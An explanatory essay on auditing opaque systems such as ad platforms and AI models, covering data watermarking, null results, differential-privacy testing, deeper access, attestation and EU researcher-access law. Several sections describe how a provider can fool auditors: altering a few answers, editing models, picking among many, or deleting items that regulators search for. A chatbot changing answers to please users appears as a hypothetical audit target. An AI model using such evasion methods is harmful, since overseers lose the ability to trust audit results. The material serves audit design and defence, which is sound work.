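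A company that removes gibberish from its training data may remove a random string too. To make filtering harder, *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used plausible passages about things that do not exist. These markers survived further training, and the researchers could check for them by asking the model questions. An author could invent a village, pick its founding year at random from 200 possibilities, and ask the model for the year. If the model has not learned from her text, its first answer has at most a 1 in 200 chance of being right. However, she has to publish something false.

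Invented facts may also survive paraphrasing better than strings or word pairs. In *Hubble*, models trained only on paraphrased biographies could still supply personal details from them. Huang and colleagues' marker usually remained detectable after they deleted words at random, replaced some with synonyms or inserted emojis. Huang and colleagues do not claim that it would survive determined rewriting, and earlier research has shown that no watermark can survive every possible rewriting.

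None of these markers helps with a book already on sale. For older texts, Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for long passages the model reproduces word for word. A long, unusual passage can work like a planted marker. If every plausible continuation is about equally likely, the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts the author tries divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion continuations, that is one in a million. The prompt must not reveal the passage, because a model can repeat text from its prompt without having trained on it.

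### Copies made by other people

Even a clear result may not show where the company got the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A company then trains a model on Wikipedia but not on her books. The model would still have a lower loss on the books than on copies that replace "Harry Potter" with "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter.

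Information did flow from Rowling's choice to the model, so an analyst who treats the company and the rest of the web as one composite system would be right to report a flow, but wrong to accuse the company of training on the books. A meaningless hidden string reduces the risk of a false accusation because nobody has a reason to write about it. It does not help if another website copies the whole page and the company collects that copy.

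A lawsuit involving Perplexity, a company that answers questions using material from the web, raises the same issue. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), Reddit created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and Perplexity's service reproduced its contents within hours. Reddit alleges that Perplexity or the data-collection companies it is suing took the post from Google's search results. If the post really was available nowhere else, its reappearance is strong evidence that the text passed through Google, but it does not show which company collected it.

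It also does not show that anyone trained a model on the post. Perplexity says it does not train models on content, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*. A service can also look up a page when a user asks a question and pass the text to a model that was not trained on it. This is the more likely explanation because the post reappeared within hours.

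## What does it mean when an experiment finds nothing?

Datta and colleagues labelled 11 of their 21 experiments on Google's ads "inconclusive". None of the 11 found a significant difference between the groups, but the researchers did not conclude that Google ignores the information they varied. A null result may mean that there is no flow, but it may also mean that the analyst used too few browsers or tried the wrong inputs, or that the system treats testers differently from other users.

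### Rules that forbid an effect and rules that require one

If the gender setting must not affect the ads, a significant difference between the ads shown to browsers set to female and those set to male is evidence that the system breaks this rule. But finding no difference never shows that the system obeys the rule because, by Theorem 2, some system that uses the setting could have produced the same results.

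The reverse holds for a rule that requires the ads to change in some way when a user removes an interest from the settings page. A significant difference in the ads then shows compliance, at least for the interest tested, but a null result does not show a breach, because Google may have had no ads related to that interest.

| Rule | Significant difference | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
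| The gender setting must not change the ads | Breach | Inconclusive |
| Removing an interest must change the ads | Compliance for that interest | Inconclusive |
| Removing an interest must reduce the number of related ads | Compliance if there are fewer, breach if there are more | Inconclusive |

Datta and colleagues found that the settings page was opaque. This looks like an exception because half of the finding is a null result, that visits to websites about substance abuse did not change the page. The null result is reliable because the claim is only about what the page showed those users, and the script read the page in every browser.

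### Too few browsers

Suppose Google shows an ad to 2% of browsers with the gender set to male and 1% of those set to female. If an analyst runs 50 browsers of each kind, the ad will appear in an average of 1 male browser and 0.5 female browsers, and in 22% of such experiments it will appear in none.

If no female browser sees the ad, at least five male browsers must see it for the permutation test to give p < 0.05. Five give p = 0.028 and four give p = 0.059. The test's power, the probability that it detects a twofold difference, is only about 0.2%.

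| Simulated users | Male browsers expected to see the ad | Female browsers expected to see the ad | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 28% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 20 | 80% |

These figures assume that the browsers do not affect one another and that the analyst tests only whether men see the ad more often. Even with 4,000 browsers, one experiment in five would miss the effect.

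AdFisher usually tests its classifier on 100 browsers, so it would have little chance of detecting a difference in one rare ad. It can have a better chance when many ads differ, because the classifier combines those differences.

### Putting a limit on the effect

A large p-value does not show that an effect is small. To show that, the analyst can use an equivalence test. She chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and tests the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. If she rejects it, she has evidence that the effect is smaller than the margin. A common way to run the test at the 0.05 level is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin.

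For example, suppose a researcher runs 4,000 browsers, half with gender set to male and half to female, and 30 of the male ones and 28 of the female ones receive the ad. The rates are 1.5% and 1.4%, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. She can report that the gender setting changes the probability of receiving this ad by less than one percentage point.

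An experiment with 100 browsers could not support that conclusion even if none of them received the ad. If Google showed the ad to 5.8% of male browsers and no female ones, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 50 male browsers received it. The result is therefore consistent with a difference of almost six percentage points.

A margin of one percentage point can be too loose for rare ads, because it would just about allow an ad to reach men at twice the rate of women, such as 2% against 1%. A limit on the ratio between the two rates may be more useful for these ads, though showing that the ratio is within the limit takes far more browsers.

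The confidence interval, unlike the permutation test, treats the browsers as independent, so it may be too narrow or too wide if an advertiser's budget limits how many browsers can see an ad. The result also applies to only one ad, while the setting might affect hundreds of others. Noninterference requires the effect to be exactly zero for every ad, which no equivalence test can establish.

### Inputs that nobody tried

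A very large experiment can put a tight limit on the effect of the gender setting for browsers that visited employment websites in May, but that limit doesn't apply to browsers that visited other sites first. A profile with 20 yes-or-no settings has over a million possible combinations, and a platform might use gender in only a few of them.

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) describes an earlier result by Boreale and Paolini that no method of estimating how much a program reveals about its secret inputs does better than trying every possible input, unless the analyst already knows a good deal about the program's outputs.

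If that is impossible, she can draw combinations at random from all those she cares about. Suppose 1% of them lead to an effect, and her test always detects it. The chance that 300 random combinations would all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 null results, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the combinations lead to an effect. This takes a lot of work, because each combination needs an experiment large enough to detect the effect. The null results also do not show that the platform obeys a rule that bans any use of gender.

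*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for systems that answer yes or no, such as a model that screens loan applications. The auditor draws questions at random from a fixed list and compares how often two groups receive a "yes". With 2,000 questions per group, there is at least a 95% chance that the gap in her sample is within 6.6 percentage points of the gap in the whole list. The guarantee comes from her random draw, so she only needs to assume that the system's answer to each question is fixed.

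### Outputs too rare to see

When a system uses randomness, even trying every input may not be enough to rule out a flow of information. The clearest results are about differential privacy, a standard for programs that publish statistics about a database and add random noise to protect the people in it. A program meets the standard with parameter ε if adding or removing one person's record never multiplies the probability of any output by more than e^ε. With ε = 0.1, no output becomes more than about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 0, the record has no influence on the output, which is noninterference from the record to the output.

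Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, asked whether an outsider could check a company's claim to meet this standard. They gave the tester much more power than an analyst of online ads has. She can run the program on any database, as often as she likes, and each run is independent of the others. She needs to be right only two-thirds of the time, and she may accept a program that misses the standard by a small amount. Even so, they proved that no finite number of runs is enough to check the claim.

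An example with two programs shows why. Each almost always gives the same dull output, but very occasionally gives a strange one.

| Program | Chance of the strange output with Ann's record | Chance without Ann's record |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 1.1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Not private | 1.1 in a billion | None |

Anyone who sees the strange output from the second program knows that Ann is in the database. But a tester who runs each program a million times on each database will almost certainly never see it, so she cannot tell the programs apart. Planning more runs doesn't solve the problem, because the strange output could be rarer still.

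A weaker standard, approximate differential privacy, allows failures with a small probability δ. This makes testing possible, but the tester needs at least 1/α² runs per database, where α is the error in δ that she will accept. A typical δ is about 10⁻⁸. If α is the same size, she needs 10¹⁶ runs, which would take over 300 years at a million runs per second.

Gilbert and McMillan also proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If a tester needs only r outputs from each database to recognise a program that falls short of the standard, an attacker who knows the program can use the same test. He takes r outputs that came from one of two databases, generates r more from a database he knows, and gives both sets to the tester. From the result, he can tell with high probability whether both sets came from the same database. A tester with r outputs therefore will not reliably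 find a violation that is too subtle for an attacker with r outputs.

*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result from testing a claimed ε to estimating ε. Without assumptions about the program, no method can guarantee an estimate within a set margin of error, however wide the margin. A guarantee is possible if the probabilities change smoothly from one output to the next, as they do for the most widely used kinds of noise.

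But the tester may have only the company's word that they change smoothly. If her estimate contradicts the company's claims, the company was wrong about either ε or the smoothness. If her estimate agrees with them, the company may be honest, or it may have misstated the smoothness in a way that misled her. Gorla and colleagues propose an extra check to detect such a misstatement, which works unless the true smoothness is close to the claimed value.

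Measuring leakage has the same difficulty. Cherubin and colleagues estimate the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate anyone could achieve when guessing a secret from the system's output. If half of all users are women and the Bayes risk is 50%, seeing the ads does not help anyone guess a user's gender. The methods they studied all approach the right answer as the number of examples grows, but no method can guarantee its accuracy from a given number of examples. This follows from the No Free Lunch theorem in machine learning, under which no learning method predicts unseen cases better than guessing when averaged over all possible systems.

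Real systems usually have some regularity that a method can use to greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. In one simulated system, similar outputs tended to come from the same secret. A method that looked for the most similar earlier output needed 333 examples, while one that simply counted outputs needed 35,016. In another system, which Cherubin and colleagues built to mislead the similarity method, that method needed 29,863 examples and the counting method needed 22,908. They recommend running several methods and using the one that converges first. They also assume that the system does not change during the measurements, which would be a risky assumption for online advertising.

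### When the system treats testers differently

An experiment can also find nothing because the system treats testers differently from other users. Datta and colleagues ran all their browsers from one IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. They point out that Google might have noticed this and stopped varying the ads, in which case their experiments would have missed a flow that affected ordinary users.

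Three of the null results on gender came from July 2014, when AdFisher was still detecting the rehab ads. Google was evidently still personalising ads for AdFisher's browsers, which offers some reassurance about those results. An analyst can include a positive control, a treatment expected to have an effect, in every experiment. If it has no effect, she should not trust the other null results. Even if it does, the system might have switched off one use of information and left another on.

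If a platform treats testers differently from other users, the experiment will usually miss a flow that exists for those other users. A company may want to hide an embarrassing use of data, but it has little reason to invent one. Datta and colleagues remark that it would be odd for Google to do something questionable only to the people looking for it. Even if a platform did, the analyst's report of a flow would be true. Ordinary protection against robots can also hide a flow, because showing every suspected robot the same generic ads makes the experiment's two groups more alike.

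An experiment can produce a false alarm if one group's script looks more robotic than the other's. For example, the sites that the treated browsers visit might trigger the platform's robot filter, and the analyst might attribute the resulting change in ads to the sites' subject.

When a rule requires an effect, a positive result can be falsely reassuring, because a company could make its privacy settings work properly only for testers. Evidence that a setting works therefore deserves as much suspicion as evidence that a platform does not discriminate.

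### Searches that a company can predict

A company does not have to recognise individual testers if it can predict what they will ask. A December 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, gives an example based on internal documents. Japanese regulators were checking how many scam ads they could find in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find such ads. They repeatedly ran these searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months, they found fewer than 100 in a week and none in the last four days.

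The documents describe the aim as making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta's spokesman said this was not misleading, because the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms.

The deletions protected some users, but they also made the regulators' searches an unfair sample. If 1,000 of 10,000 scam ads match the regulators' keywords, deleting those 1,000 cuts the regulators' count to zero but the total by only 10%. Regulators could have avoided this by adding new search terms, chosen at random from a long list, each time they checked.

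A company can also behave well throughout an audit and change its system afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) analyses this possibility and describes it as an open question whether practical auditing methods could withstand such manipulation.

### How few altered answers can hide a bias

Godinot and colleagues calculated how much a company would have to falsify if it knew all the audit questions in advance. Their auditor asks a yes-or-no model about people from two groups and fails the model if the gap between the groups' rates of "yes" exceeds a set tolerance. The company leaves its model unchanged and alters some of the answers it gives the auditor. The number of answers it must alter is at least

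(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group,

rounded up to a whole number. With 400 questions divided equally between the groups, each altered answer changes one group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. Two altered answers are enough to hide a gap that exceeds the tolerance by one point.

This example is less alarming than it sounds, because random variation in a sample of 400 is much larger than one point. Hiding an excess of 20 points would take 40 altered answers, a tenth of the total. An unbalanced audit is easier to manipulate. If only 40 of the 400 questions concern the smaller group, hiding a 20-point excess takes only eight altered answers.

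### Check questions and hidden questions

One defence is to include questions to which the auditor already knows the system's real answer, perhaps because she asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company alters one of these answers, she catches it. Suppose the company alters m of n answers and fails to recognise each check question with probability q. With k check questions, the chance of catching the company is

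1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

The table gives the results for 400 questions and q = 0.8.

| Altered answers | 5 check questions | 50 check questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 40 | 34% | 98% |

Check questions therefore expose large manipulations well but often miss small ones. A different answer also does not prove manipulation if the system uses randomness or has changed since the auditor first asked.

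Godinot and colleagues combine check questions with a way to hide which answers the auditor reads. The company first answers a much longer list of questions and commits to those answers. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The company doesn't know which answers to alter, so it has to alter many more.

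One calculation of the effect of hidden questions used a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In this example, the company wanted to hide half of the model's gap of 16.4 percentage points between racial groups. In an ordinary audit, the company would have to alter 39 of 1,389 answers, and an auditor with 50 check questions would catch it 68% of the time. With hidden questions, it would have to alter 156 of 2,778 answers, and the auditor would catch it 90% of the time.

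With 50 check questions, the method raised the chance of detection only from 1.5% to 2.8% for a model that classified hateful posts in different languages. The improvement was small because the smallest language group made up only 8% of the list and the gap was under one point.

This defence needs a regulator who can make the company take part. It also assumes that the long list represents the system's real use, since the company knows the list and could behave well only on those questions. An outside analyst who visits a website with simulated users cannot impose this procedure.

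### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor who cannot hide her questions may still notice implausible answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor who has a private set of cases with known correct answers. She suspects manipulation if the system's answers differ from the correct ones too often.

The auditor has to keep her set of cases secret, so she can't rely on a public dataset. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if a company knows exactly what she considers plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

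Secrecy does not always stop a company from deceiving an auditor. In simulations, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups without raising suspicion. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero in one test, which involved recognising whether a celebrity was smiling in a photograph. In the other three tests, including two on predicting employment from census data, companies could still hide some of the gap. Even unaltered models often make mistakes on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate many wrong answers, and a dishonest company can hide its alterations among them.

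The defence is harder to apply to advertising, because there is no correct ad for a given user. An analyst could use expectations instead, for example that someone who has just visited ten car websites will see some car ads, but these are much weaker than known answers.

### Comparing testers with ordinary users

The platform has no testers to recognise if real users supply the data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which organisations such as hospitals and employers audit a language model together. Each sends the model its own cases and shares only counts, such as how many people in each group received a "yes". The method assumes that the platform cannot distinguish these queries from normal traffic.

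The auditor now has to trust the participants. In a simulation with 20 honest organisations, adding two that reported false counts was enough to make an unfair model pass. Biswas and colleagues therefore have each organisation compare every other participant's latest counts with that participant's earlier ones, and give less weight to those that are inconsistent. With this protection, models with a large or moderate bias never passed, even when 49% of participants were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small false adjustment can change the verdict. The researchers assume that dishonest participants do not coordinate.

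Pooling ordinary cases solves the recognition problem but gives up random assignment, so a gap between men and women does not show that the model uses gender.

For advertising, an analyst could recruit volunteers and compare their ads with those of her simulated users. If the volunteers' ads reflect their browsing much more closely than the simulated users' ads do, the platform may be treating the simulated users as robots, and she should discount her null results. She could also ask each volunteer to toss a coin to choose the gender in their ad settings. This would restore random assignment among real people if the volunteers keep that setting and the platform does not recognise them as study participants.

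## What further access would settle what experiments cannot?

To address an outside analyst's doubts, a company could give her a test copy of its system, show her its advertising records or let her read its source code. Each would let her do something she can't do from outside, but she would still have to trust someone about things she couldn't check.

### A copy that can be reset

Suppose the analyst has a copy of the whole advertising system, including a frozen set of advertisers' bids and budgets. If she can reset the copy and fix its random numbers, any difference between the ads shown to a female user and those shown to a male user proves that the software used the gender setting.

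Fixing the random numbers also saves work. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 at each request, and shows ad A to women if the number is below 0.5 and to men if it is below 0.6. In ordinary runs, a woman and a man would see different ads half the time, but so would two women. If the woman and the man get the same number, they see different ads only when it falls between 0.5 and 0.6. This happens in one pair of runs in ten, and a single such pair proves that gender affects which ad is shown. With fifty pairs, the analyst has a 99.5% chance of finding one.

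However, software can use the gender setting without having probabilistic interference. Suppose women see ad A if a random number is below 0.5, and men see it if the number is 0.5 or above. Given the same number, a woman and a man always see different ads, but each has an even chance of seeing A, so nobody can infer gender from the ads. To prove that the probabilities differ, the analyst would have to try every possible random number or read the program.

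A test account on the live system is much less useful than a copy of the system, because wiping the account's profile would not reset the rest of the composite system.

Companies that update their models constantly could keep the old versions. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) recommends this so that people can contest a decision using the model that made it. An analyst using any copy has to trust that it matches the system the public uses and that resetting it restores everything that matters.

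### Records of bids and targeting

An earlier example gave four reasons why men might see a coaching company's ad while women see a shop's. The analyst could tell these reasons apart if the platform showed her every ad's bid, predicted click rate and final score.

| What depends on gender | What differs in the records for women and men |
|---|---|
| The coaching company bids less for women | The coaching company's bid |
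| The shop bids more for women | The shop's bid |
| The platform expects fewer women to click the coaching ad | The predicted click rate |
| A programmer lowered the coaching ad's score for women | The final score, although the bid and click rate are the same |

She could also recalculate the auction. In the third case, the coaching company pays a dollar per click and the platform expects 1% of women to click, so the ad scores 1 cent and loses to the shop's 2 cents. With the men's rate of 3%, it would have scored 3 cents and won. So the lower prediction kept the ad from women in that auction. To find out why the platform made that prediction, she would need the data used to train its software.

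These records are most useful for requests from the analyst's own browsers, because she assigned their gender settings at random. She can compare the recorded winning ads with the ones her browsers received, but she has to trust the platform about the losing bids, except for any she placed herself.

EU law already makes some of this information public. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to publish a repository of advertising data (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 39, each entry must name the advertiser and state whether the ad targeted particular groups and, if so, the main criteria used. An entry for the coaching ads would have shown whether the company had targeted men, but not what its rivals bid or what Google predicted.

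### Data donated by real users

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. Researchers can ask volunteers to request their data and share it, a method known as data donation. The donated data shows what real people received, and sometimes part of what the system has stored about them.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the notes, or "memories", that ChatGPT keeps about its users for later conversations. Eighty people donated their histories, which contained 2,050 memories. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something, though the search for such requests relied on words such as "remember" and "save" and could have missed other wordings. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks, but 7% of the memories contained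 data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often about health.

Dash and colleagues report that 54% of participants had at least one such memory. This must mean 54% of the 65 participants who had any memories, because the paper also reports that 91% had memories containing personal data, and only 81% of the 80 volunteers had any memories at all. So about 35 people had such a memory, or 44% of all the volunteers. The volunteers were not typical users. They were recruited through a website for research participants, nearly three-quarters were men, and each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. A language model classified which memories were sensitive, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

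The memories often repeat what users said, so they show that information flows from the conversation into storage. But because nobody randomly assigned people to have a memory about their health, we can't tell from the memories alone whether having one later changed an answer or an ad.

### Reading the code and the model's weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send queries, and recommends two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor examine and modify the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned during training). "Outside-the-box" access covers the source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

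Their main argument is about showing that a failure is absent, which no finite number of queries can do without further assumptions. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please users who say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can compare answers only to the questions she thinks of. If she has the weights, she can also record the model's internal activity and train a classifier to predict the user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, the model probably has nothing to base different answers on. This would be stronger evidence than a list of matching answers, though a better classifier might succeed. A successful classifier would not show that the user's politics affect the answers, because a model can represent them without using them.

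Source code can sometimes give a simpler answer. If the program that chooses the ads never reads the gender setting, or anything derived from it, then the setting cannot affect which ads it chooses. But if the setting is one of thousands of inputs to a learned model, a cautious analysis will report a possible flow, and the auditor will still have to measure its size. The code does not contain the advertisers' instructions, so an auditor can use it to prove noninterference for the platform but not for the composite system of platform and advertisers.

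*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, and that companies should not offer other information in its place, because models with the same training data or training procedure can behave very differently. Black-box access also protects trade secrets, costs less, and lets an auditor repeat a test after a company changes its model.

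Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always enough, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. As an example of what internal information can reveal, they cite Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave reactions such as the angry face five times the weight of a "like" and so unintentionally promoted emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An earlier look at how the company had set up the system might have prompted it to reconsider.

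The results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice only if the company cannot recognise the auditor's queries and does not change the system afterwards. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the match is guaranteed.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Companies worry that auditors with deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that the weights can stay on the company's servers. An auditor could develop her tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the company to run on the real one. She could also work at the company's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater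 risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

Remote access is still difficult to design. Some results that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests.

A stronger objection is that white-box audits are expensive, since they need specialists and often have to be adapted to each system. Access to a company's code and documentation can save some of this effort. For example, an auditor who wants to train a model further to see what it can do could reuse settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding.

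### What auditors can catch at each level of disclosure

Chou and colleagues examined how a company could engineer a particular decision and still pass an audit. One method is to edit a finished model. Suppose a lender scores applicants with two decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants to the left or right, and each side adds a number to their score. The lender wants to raise Ann's score without changing anyone else's, so it raises the number on the left side of the first tree by 1 and lowers the number on the right side of the second by 1.

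| Applicant | First tree | Second tree | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Left (+1) | Left (0) | +1 |
| Ben | Left (+1) | Right (−1) | 0 |
| Cal | Right (0) | Left (0) | 0 |

Real models have many more numbers to adjust. Chou and colleagues tried this on four public datasets about credit, income and reoffending. They could reverse the decision for every person in their validation data except one, while changing a standard measure of the model's error by no more than 1%.

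The other method is to train many ordinary models and keep one that gives the desired decision. With models whose error was within 1% of a good-faith choice, this could reverse the decisions for 5% of people in the income dataset and 49% in the smaller credit dataset. When the models also had to pass several other performance checks, the figures fell to 3% and 35%.

The table gives Chou and colleagues' assessment of which method an auditor would catch. Each row adds to the access in the row above.

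| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Answers to her own queries | Missed | Missed |
| Training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| A plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

An auditor with the data and code can detect edits to the model by retraining it. But if the company picked the model from hundreds, retraining will reproduce it without revealing the ones the company rejected. The table is based on reasoning, not trials with real auditors, and assumes that companies will be vague about what they did but will not fabricate documents or outputs.

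These methods also create a flow that no inspection of the finished model would reveal. Suppose the lender wants to refuse Ann because she is suing it. The lawsuit is not an input to the model, so the model satisfies noninterference from the lawsuit to the decision. The information reaches the decision through the developer, who chose the model. To detect this flow, the auditor has to include the developer in the composite system.

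Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidelines and standards, along with 11 court rulings. In most of the fields they covered, a regulator or court can, in at least some cases, request training data or code. No field's rules require companies to register their plans in advance.

### Is the inspected system the one people use?

An auditor who has read the whole program still needs to know that the company is running it. To prove this, the company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the version the auditor inspected. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters the program or the weights. The company then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which shows, without revealing the program, that the version with that fingerprint produced the answer from the user's input. Creating such a proof for a large model takes far more computing than running the model.

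Hardware attestation requires far fewer resources. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded in a protected part of its memory and signs it with the chip's secret key. The user's device checks the signature before sending any data. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has stolen the key or tampered with the chip.

Neither method shows that a program is harmless, since a program that chooses ads by gender can pass both checks. Both methods also cover only the software that the company includes. If separate software added a sponsor's instructions to a prompt before it reached the model, the proof would still be valid. If the company sent proofs only to auditors, it could run a different program for everyone else.

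A company can also use cryptography to prove that a particular training run produced its model, even if it cannot share the data. Chou and colleagues recommend this as a defence against edited models, but warn that the company supplies the training data and could manipulate that instead.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of this information from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 28 of these services after the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. ChatGPT counts as a search engine and has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI will then have to keep a public repository of any ads that ChatGPT shows in the EU.

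*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can apply for data. Under Article 40(12), they ask the company for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), they ask a national regulator for other data the company holds. The Weizenbaum Institute gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples.

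The recitals of the Commission's regulation on this procedure also mention data on ad targeting, advertising prices and the results of A/B tests. The test results could be especially valuable to an analyst because the company has already randomly assigned treatments to real users.

To use Article 40(4), researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request". Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, in the Law Reform Commission's revised text, requires the company to provide the data. But according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the company can first ask for changes to the request, which may lead to mediation.

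This procedure became available in October 2025 and has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

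Researchers have to specify the data they need without knowing what a company holds. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that this could lead to refusals. Companies must publish catalogues of their data to help researchers, but Weller described those published so far as highly superficial.

Public data has also been difficult to access. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes companies rejecting applications on the grounds that the research is not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU. It also notes that the data researchers receive can differ from what ordinary users see. The Commission has fined X and accepted commitments from AliExpress over access to public data. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

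### The Commission's powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

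This power could give the Commission's experts the kind of access that Casper and colleagues want, but it gives outside researchers no right to that access. It applies to models, so it may not cover the separate software that runs an ad auction. The Commission can use the Digital Services Act for that software, because the Act requires very large services to explain their algorithms to regulators.

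### The legal risks of simulated accounts

Until these routes work better, many analysts will keep relying on simulated users. This often breaks a platform's terms of service, which commonly ban false accounts and automated browsing.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Researchers who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job websites for discrimination challenged the Act, and in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal district court held that breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under it. The Supreme Court also interpreted the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether limits that exist only in a contract can make access unauthorised.

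A platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal court in California found that a data company had broken LinkedIn's terms because it scraped profiles and its contractors used false accounts. Academic researchers have no general exemption from such claims.

In the EU, Article 40(12) gives some protection to researchers who collect public data. The Commission ruled against X partly because the company's terms banned eligible researchers from scraping such data. But the article does not mention false accounts, and the ads that a platform selects for one logged-in user may not count as publicly accessible. An analyst could avoid the legal risk by asking the platform for permission, but the platform would then know which accounts were hers.

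### The least access that would answer each question

The table lists the least access that would answer each question left open by an experiment on the gender setting.

| Open question | Least access needed | What the analyst must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty: does the software definitely use the setting? | A copy of the whole system that she can reset, with control of its random numbers | The copy matches the live system, and the reset is complete |
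| Cause: whose choice made the ads differ? | Bids, targeting, predictions and scores for her own browsers' requests | The records are accurate and complete |
| Cause: did anybody intend the difference? | Internal documents and messages | The company has not withheld or altered any |
| Absence: is the platform's software free of any flow from the setting? | Code and weights, with attestation that every user can check | The chip's manufacturer, and that the inspection covered all the software that affects the ads |
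| Prevalence: how many real users see a particular ad? | The platform's records for a random sample of users; donated data gives a rough estimate | The sample is random, and the records are accurate |
| Prevalence: how much does the setting change what real users see, on average? | A randomised test on a representative sample of users, such as a platform's own A/B test | The platform assigned users at random and reported all the results |
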